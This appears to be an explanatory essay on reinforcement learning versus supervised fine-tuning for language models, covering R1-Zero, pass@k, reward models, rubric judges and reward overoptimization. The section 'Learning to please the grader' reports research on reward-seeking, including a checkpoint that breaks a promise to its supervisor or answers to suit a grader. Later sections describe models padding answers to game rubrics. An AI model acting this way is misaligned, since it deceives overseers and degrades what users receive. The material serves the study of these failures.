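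Their theory is that RL gives the decision and the solution equal weight, while in SFT the hundreds of tokens in the solution outweigh the few that express the decision. That can't be the whole explanation, because an RL update includes those hundreds of tokens too, and SFT also weights each token equally. A simpler difference is that RL reinforces a second attempt when it ends in a correct answer and discourages abandoning an answer that was right. Ren and colleagues found that their stronger models learned to backtrack and check their work from demonstrations alone, so the claim that SFT consistently fails at self-correction is too strong.

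### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, is the best-known test of how much a model can learn from scores without demonstrations. DeepSeek trained its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO and no prior SFT. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required places. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it expected the model to exploit their flaws.

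Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. On AIME 2024, accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent in the paper's first version, and to 77.9 per cent in the version that *Nature* published later in 2025. Accuracy reached 86.7 per cent when the most common of 64 answers to each question was used.

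The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, although no reward depended on length. Longer reasoning let the model check steps and try alternatives, and these habits became more common because rollouts that contained them succeeded more often. DeepSeek found that the word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after about 8,000 training steps. In one response, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, because the reward didn't depend on readability or on keeping to one language.

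*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, added two qualifications within months. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes wrote such reflections before any RL. They also traced part of the growth in length to GRPO's averaging over tokens, which penalizes each token of a wrong response less when the response is long. Removing this bias stopped wrong responses from growing ever longer and did not reduce accuracy.

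R1-Zero shows that scoring the final answer is enough to make a model reflect dependably when it reflected only occasionally before, and that the gain in accuracy can be very large. It is unclear how closely its base model resembles one trained only on ordinary web text. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) doubts that base models with minimal ability to reason step by step still exist, since developers now include reasoning examples before RL begins.

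### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Accuracy on a single attempt can't settle this, because a model that solves a problem one time in fifty scores almost the same as one that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take a test with two problems, and a model that RL makes much better at the first and slightly worse at the second.

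| | Pass rate, problem 1 | Pass rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 52% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on one attempt. From seven attempts onwards the untrained model is ahead.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the mathematics experiments used base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Throughout the experiments, the RL-trained models did better with few attempts per problem (small k), but the starting models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at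 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

Almost every AIME problem that the RL-trained model could solve was one that its base model could also solve. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL-trained model's responses were under the base model. On the two problems they checked, the responses were typical of what the base model already tended to write. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's reasoning had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k. They concluded that current RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation can teach it new ones.

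One objection is that pass@k in mathematics counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of producing the right answer within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the RL-trained DAPO model outperformed its 32-billion-parameter base model on the AIME even at large k.

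Guessing does not explain all of the correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Their programming results show the same crossover, and guessing is an unlikely explanation there because few wrong programs pass a full set of tests. But the AIME sample had only six or seven problems for each model, too few to say how much guessing affected those curves.

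A second difficulty is what "already able" means. A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts. That answer is fair for the problems they tested, but it makes ability a matter of degree. If RL raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, it has in practice given the model an ability.

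*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reports changes of roughly this kind. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, although none of the starting model's samples had been correct. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, where it was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as in the earlier experiments.

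A cleaner test used skills that no pretraining text could contain. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. They first taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters what each function does, then hid the definitions and trained it with RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve chains of three or more functions, which it had not trained on and had almost never solved before. RL on single functions did not produce this ability, and neither did SFT on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems. RL taught the model to combine steps it already knew, provided that the training problems required it to combine them.

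*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to the original paper's title with its own. It argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if training follows a curriculum, meaning a planned progression of problems. A curriculum can help because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but may come to solve it after practicing on easier ones.

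Yue and colleagues found that fairly short RL on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and can lose some rare ones. As of late 2026, this still describes the runs they examined, but it has not held up as a general limit on RL. They did not present it as one, and they named continued scaling and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit. Developers have since pursued both. Lambert estimates that the largest runs use around a million environments and more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time, and that RL now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. Beam, a recent model, was trained with more than 100 million rollouts, about 20 times as many as R1-Zero. We can't infer what such a run is unable to teach from pass@k curves for open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

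### Why responses become less varied

Even when RL adds abilities, it often makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. The toy model from the start shows one reason. It gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.6, and the correct answers B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. B and C earn the same reward, but B gains more from training because it starts out more likely. If the model follows the expected RL push in small steps, C first rises from 10 to about 12 per cent as A shrinks, then falls as B keeps growing. C is down to about 8 per cent when the pass rate reaches 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent when it reaches 99.

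In real training, the updates also depend on which responses happen to be sampled. A group of eight rollouts may not include C at all, while each success for B lowers C's logit a little. With a baseline of 0.4, a rollout of B changes the three logits by (−0.36, +0.42, −0.06). A failure raises the logits of both correct answers. This fits another result from Zhu and colleagues, whose models kept or improved their pass@k at large k when they learned only from failures, but lost some of it when they learned only from successes.

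Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues measured the narrowing directly in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (ICLR 2026). They sampled many solutions to mathematical problems from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and grouped the solutions by similarity. RL mainly reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, while SFT on reasoning traces increased the number of distinct correct ones. They also drew the solutions as a graph in which each point is a kind of reasoning step, and measured how often the solutions visited each point. After RL, visit frequency fell about 2.5 times as steeply as before from the most used steps to the least used, so a few steps accounted for most of the visits. After SFT, it fell about a third as steeply as before.

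Much of this narrowing is an improvement, since losing different wrong solutions does no harm and a person who asks one question wants one reliable answer. The lost variety matters when a program will check many attempts and keep the best. It also matters when RL will continue, because if a model always responds in the same way, there are no differences between its responses to score.

Sampling more randomly from the RL-trained model recovers only part of the pass@k it lost. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which evens out token probabilities, until the model's output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 also improved pass@k slightly.

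Other remedies change what the update rewards. DAPO raised the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability from the usual 20 per cent to 28 per cent, and left the limit on decreases unchanged. Under the 20 per cent limit, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1, so the limit mainly restricts rare choices. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) gave extra reward to correct proofs that the model had been unlikely to write, which improved results when the model could make many attempts.

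Pass@k itself can also be the training objective, as in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The derivative of pass@k with respect to the pass rate p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, this is about 7 on a problem the model solves 2 per cent of the time and less than a millionth on one it solves 90 per cent of the time. Training on pass@k therefore mainly reinforces rare successes and barely reinforces what the model already does well.

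The evidence on KL penalties conflicts. The Nvidia team credits a penalty with keeping its model's responses varied during long training, in which the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, single-attempt accuracy barely changed but pass@128 dropped sharply. The two runs differed in length, data and handling of the reference model, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

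### Learning to please the grader

A reward reinforces everything that led to it, including reasoning that nobody intended to teach. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 per cent of the rollouts in which it considers how its work will be graded, and in 50 per cent of the others. RL will make thinking about the grader more common, even though no one scored that thinking.

Researchers call the result reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward to seek. A model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

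Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a way to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy favors the style its grader supposedly rewards, the difference in their code measures reward-seeking.

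The researchers used documents instead of telling the model in the prompt because a capable model may suspect that a statement in the prompt is part of a test. The documents also had to describe two opposed preferences, because when they described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders. All three versions were trained with SFT, so demonstrations can also teach this disposition,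 but someone has to put it in them, while RL can produce it without anyone intending it.

The main experiment applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, but they should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

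The team then studied honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
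| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points over the run, and a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it was given any documents. Its honesty under the other set of documents depended on what it had learned about the grader, so it might not stay honest where it expected no grading.

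The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example that didn't use invented documents. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models to hack their rewards. On one feature of code style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues note that Redwood also judged Kimi K2.5 to have taken up hacking less strongly.

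These results come from one company's run, before the safety training that a released model would receive. A short course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), repeated the test on Olmo 3's published checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. The amount or variety of RL may explain the difference, but a single failed replication can't identify the cause.

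Theory gives some reason to suspect that varied training encourages reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on a range of models and RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, of which reward-seeking is a leading example. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, also found that sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even when it starts out very rare.

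A trick that suits one kind of task is reinforced only by rollouts on that task. If developers spread the same amount of training over a hundred kinds of task, each such trick receives about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all of them. Greater variety may therefore strengthen this habit, even though it usually corrects a model that has learned a narrow shortcut. Adding tasks removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of them, and a model that predicts its grader correctly keeps earning the reward.

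## When is scoring a response easier than writing one?

SFT needs a written response for every training prompt, and online RL needs a score for every rollout, so the choice between them depends partly on which is easier to get. A hard sudoku can take a person an hour to solve, but a program can check a completed one just by confirming that the printed digits are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Anyone who can write that program can score a model's attempts without solving a puzzle.

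In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference asymmetry of verification and points out that people can often create it by doing some work in advance. Checking a solution to a competition problem from scratch is hard, but comparing its answer with an answer key is trivial. Reading unfamiliar code for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests finds many of them in seconds. Mathematicians can do something similar by stating a theorem in a formal language. Software can then confirm that every step of a proof written in that language follows from the rules, even though the proof may take years to find.

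People can also judge things they would struggle to write. Many of us could pick the better of two summaries of a rambling post without being able to write an excellent one. Such judgements are less certain than a sudoku check. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time when choosing between pairs of summaries.

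For some tasks, scoring a response is no easier than writing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and proposing a diet is much quicker than finding out whether it is healthy. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. By this rule, training is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, and when scoring is fast, works on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank one solution above another. This is a rule of thumb, not a measured law, but the last condition follows directly from how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal scores.

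### Programs, reward models and rubrics

A checking program takes effort to write but very little compute to run. Such programs suit puzzles, mathematics with known answers, formal proofs and code whose required behaviour can be written as tests. They can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or accept a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds written criteria to mathematical rewards to penalise spurious steps.

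A reward model is a language model with its last layer changed to output one number instead of token probabilities. Developers train it on pairs of responses, using the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two scores differ by 1, σ is 0.73, so the reward model gives a 73 per cent chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring response. Most of the money goes to paying people to compare responses. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied the training data 72 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 70 per cent of the time. Labellers agreed with each other about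 73 per cent of the time.

Reward models are useful for judging qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, such as helpfulness or how good a summary is. Their errors tend to follow patterns. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model in training kept apologising because this earned high scores, and the run collapsed.

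A rubric is a list of criteria for a response, usually with weights. Another model, the judge, checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 4/6, or 0.67. Rubrics suit open questions in medicine, science and research, where a good answer has several parts that an expert can name.

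The price of the judge matters because it must grade every rollout. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token, only for occasional checks. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each rollout. At the prices they list, grading about 5.3 million rollouts, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote, would cost about $3,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $72,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

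Cheaper judge models make more mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. On science criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority 76 per cent of the time, wrongly gave credit 20 per cent of the time and wrongly withheld it 4 per cent of the time. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed 92 per cent of the time. Judges often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or made a related but different claim.

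### Early evidence from comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on about 123,000 Reddit posts and the short summaries their posters had written. They then collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained reward models on them and ran RL from the fine-tuned models. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RL-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an SFT-only model ten times as large.

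A model of any size that imitated the posters perfectly would score about 50 per cent on this test. The smaller model scored higher because the comparisons recorded which summaries people preferred, and some of those were better than the typical poster's.

Part of the RL models' advantage over SFT came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RL models learned to use nearly all the space allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the score of a 6.7-billion-parameter RL model from 70 to 65 per cent and removed about a third of its lead over SFT at that size.

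The two kinds of data also differed in quality. The demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written, while contractors trained and monitored by the researchers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* acknowledges that the researchers did not test what the same budget would have achieved if spent on high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can take a model beyond its demonstrations, but not that they teach more per hour of labor than carefully written demonstrations would.

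Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general requests with InstructGPT, using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 and a further 31,000 prompts for RL. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result is little help in comparing SFT with RL, because that GPT-3 had received neither. In a more useful comparison, InstructGPT won about 73 per cent of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only SFT. InstructGPT had also received SFT, so this result reflects the benefit of adding rankings and RL to demonstrations.

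### Rubric rewards for medicine and research

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several scorers with SFT in medicine, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and held back 1,000 others for testing.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
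| RL, judge gives an overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

RL did only slightly better than SFT when the judge had no guidance, but much better when it had a good rubric. The best rubrics came from reference answers, so written responses were still useful for scoring. However, the test favours this approach because it also grades with rubrics. The paper's main experiments also used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to grade the finished models, so some of the gain may reflect flaws that GPT-4o-mini misses.

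Another weakness of ordinary rubrics for research reports is that their authors may not know the facts. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by giving the rubric-writing model web search results and several of the trained model's reports to compare. Throughout training, the rubric-writing model added criteria for new strengths and new faults, such as copying sources word for word to improve a citation score. The system then discarded criteria on which all the reports scored the same. In effect, this made scoring easier than writing by giving the scorer information that the writer did not have.

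Averaged over four benchmarks of long answers, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.9 with search tools and no further training. SFT on about 16,000 examples from GPT-5 raised this to 53.9, and RL then raised it to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research system at the time. SFT gained nearly twice as many points as RL in about one two-hundredth of the computing time (136 GPU-hours versus 27,000), but only because a stronger model was available to copy. RL made its further gain with a weaker judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and rubrics from GPT-4.1.

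### Why a detour through a scorer can help

A reward model learns about human preferences only from comparisons between responses, so training on its scores can't add information about those preferences and may lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore ask why anyone should train a reward model and then run RL when methods such as DPO can train the language model directly on the same comparisons.

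They first prove that in an ideal case the detour makes no difference. Suppose that every available scorer has the form r(y) = log π(y) for some model π that we could also have trained directly. Finding the scorer that best fits the comparisons is then the same problem as finding the best-fitting π. If we now run RL on that scorer, with a bonus for varied responses, the optimum gives each response a probability proportional to

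exp(r(y)) = exp(log π(y)) = π(y)

RL has returned the model that we could have fitted in one step.

In practice, they found that online DPO beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model and optimiser for both versions. The offline version used the human comparisons directly. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a new pair.

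Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version hardly helped, which counts against the idea that its advantage comes from extra samples making optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when the comparisons covered only summaries from one model, so it did not depend on training the scorer on unusually varied data.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the scorer helps because it is simpler than the behaviour it scores. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 prompts with eight possible responses each. There are 8¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose one response per prompt, so specifying one of these combinations takes 3,000 bits. Now suppose that quality depends only on five yes-or-no features with fixed weights, and that scorers differ only in which features they count as good or bad. There are then 32 possible scorers, and specifying one takes only five bits. If each scorer has a single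 best response to every prompt, learning the scorer first reduces the search to 32 sets of responses. RL then has to find the responses that the chosen scorer rates highest.

Real models also generalise from one prompt to another, so the true difference must be far smaller than 3,000 bits versus five. But Swamy and colleagues found signs that scoring summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the writing model picked the best of many samples about as well as reward models of its size, and larger reward models gave no clear improvement.

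If their explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when scoring is no easier than writing. They tested this in two ways. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which take little planning, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they replaced the usual judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. To predict that score, a reward model would need to have learned the human summary for each post, and a model that had learned it could simply write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

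Both results fit the explanation but have other possible causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L gives poor guidance whether or not writing is as hard as scoring. The experiments used small models on one main task and compared online with offline preference training instead of RL with SFT. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives. They expect a larger gap on tasks that need longer planning, but did not test this.

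The puzzle also doesn't arise for every scorer. For example, a program that runs tests on new code produces information that wasn't in any demonstration, which is enough to explain the advantage of online RL with that program.

### When writing is easier than scoring

A newspaper could show a model its house style with fifty edited articles. Scoring that style is harder because editors follow many habits they have never put into words. A rubric might cover spelling and paragraph length but miss the tone. As in the ROUGE-L case, a scorer would need to contain most of what the model has to learn. LIMA showed that about a thousand demonstrations can be enough to teach a tone.

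Long reports take a long time to score. If a report makes 200 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, a thorough grader needs nearly 17 hours for one report and about 267 hours for a single GRPO group of 16. A judge with access to sources can work much faster, but it may accept a false claim that sounds plausible and has a citation.

Tests of code cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need almost 600 years to test them all. Code can therefore pass every test and earn full reward with a security flaw in it, and an attacker has to find only one input that exploits the flaw. A formal proof can cover all inputs at once, but only for the properties that someone has specified.

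Other outcomes take too long to measure to be used as rewards in RL. A trial of a diet or a teaching method may take months or years, while an RL run needs scores for thousands of updates. Developers can train on a quicker substitute, such as an expert's prediction of the outcome, but the model then learns to score well on the prediction, which may not match the actual outcome.

SFT still requires judgement in all these cases. A developer who can't recognise insecure code, for example, can't choose secure demonstrations. But an expert can check each demonstration once, slowly, before training begins. An RL scorer must grade millions of new responses as the model changes, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including responses the scorer mistakenly grades too highly.

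### How scores rise while quality falls

Suppose a medical rubric lists ten points an answer should mention. A careful answer covers six correctly, while a padded one mentions all ten but gets four wrong. If the judge checks only whether each point appears, the careful answer scores 0.6 and the padded one scores 1, so training favours the padded answer.

Random errors alone would do less damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyse a case where the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, responses that score one point higher are still half a point better on average. Quality falls only when the scorer's errors get worse in the direction that training moves the model.

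To measure this without employing people for every test, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For RL, the large model's score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

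Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, R peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4 and falls back to zero at about 55. Larger reward models reached higher peaks, and more comparison data also helped. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it did not improve the quality the model reached at a given KL divergence.

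Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same thing with human judges. When they optimized too far against their reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. OpenAI's account includes an over-trained summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, which begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, show the same rise and fall, so the problem is not confined to online RL.

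Even with newer models and scorers, training can keep raising the score after the responses have stopped improving. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and graded its answers to HealthBench's hardest questions with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In the science domain, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

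The decline can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on a small test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set was 43 points lower than before training, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. At intervals during training, they measured what share of the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit were rejected by all three leading models. That share grew from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with gpt-oss-120b.

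The better judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 86 per cent of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded things that an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than every way it could mislead. Less than 9 per cent depended on the absence of faults or on whether statements were true.

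Models made all of these judgments and may share blind spots, and each set-up had only one training run. Results were also better on HealthBench, where the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, and the one trained with the weaker judge lost only a quarter of its gain after its peak.

Developers have several partial remedies. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earned a high score. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's science score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4, but the score still fell at least 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, but helps less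 each time. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on test comparisons, but often lose that advantage once another model trains against them. A scorer's accuracy on existing responses is therefore a poor guide to how long it will stay reliable during training.

### Domains compared

| Domain | Practical scorer | What it tends to miss | Easier to score or to write? |
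|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku and similar puzzles | Program that checks the rules | Almost nothing | Score |
| Mathematics with known answers | Program that compares answers | Bad reasoning behind a correct answer | Score |
| Formal proofs | Proof-checking software | A theorem stated differently from what its author meant | Score |
| Code with tests | Program that runs the tests | Security flaws and untested cases | Score for ordinary behaviour, neither for security |
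| Summaries and general assistance | Reward model trained on comparisons | Padding and other features that people mistake for quality | Usually score |
| Medical and scientific answers | Rubric and judge model | False or irrelevant additions | Score, if the rubric also penalises faults |
| Long research reports | Rubric and a judge with access to sources | Plausible errors that take hours to find | Depends on the cost of checking |
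| House style | Editors, or a judge with examples | Habits that nobody has put into words | Write |
| Diets, teaching methods and other slow outcomes | Expert prediction of the result | Whether the proposal works | Write, though good demonstrations are also hard to identify |

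## How much can a model learn from one example?

A score is often easier to get than a written answer, but it contains less information. We measure information in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit, and learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits, so less likely events provide more.

Take a question with one correct answer, to which the model gives probability p. In SFT the model receives the answer, which provides −log₂ p bits. In online RL the model writes an answer and receives a pass or a fail. A pass provides −log₂ p bits and a fail provides −log₂(1 − p). The average over passes and fails is called the entropy of p:

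H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance p of the correct answer | Bits from receiving the answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

When p is 0.001, the answer provides about 870 times as much information as the average score. A pass provides as much as the answer, 9.97 bits, but 999 attempts in 1,000 fail, and each failure provides about 0.0014 bits. A model that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of guessing one particular token.

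A score can never contain more information than the correct answer, because anyone who has the answer can work out whether a guess matches it. Scoring looks better when p is 0.9 only because the two columns measure different things. The 0.15 bits apply when the model's favoured answer is correct, while the 0.47 bits are an average over passes and fails. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others. Averaged over the model's own probabilities, the correct answer then provides 1.13 bits, and a score for the favoured answer provides 0.47.

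### Bits per token

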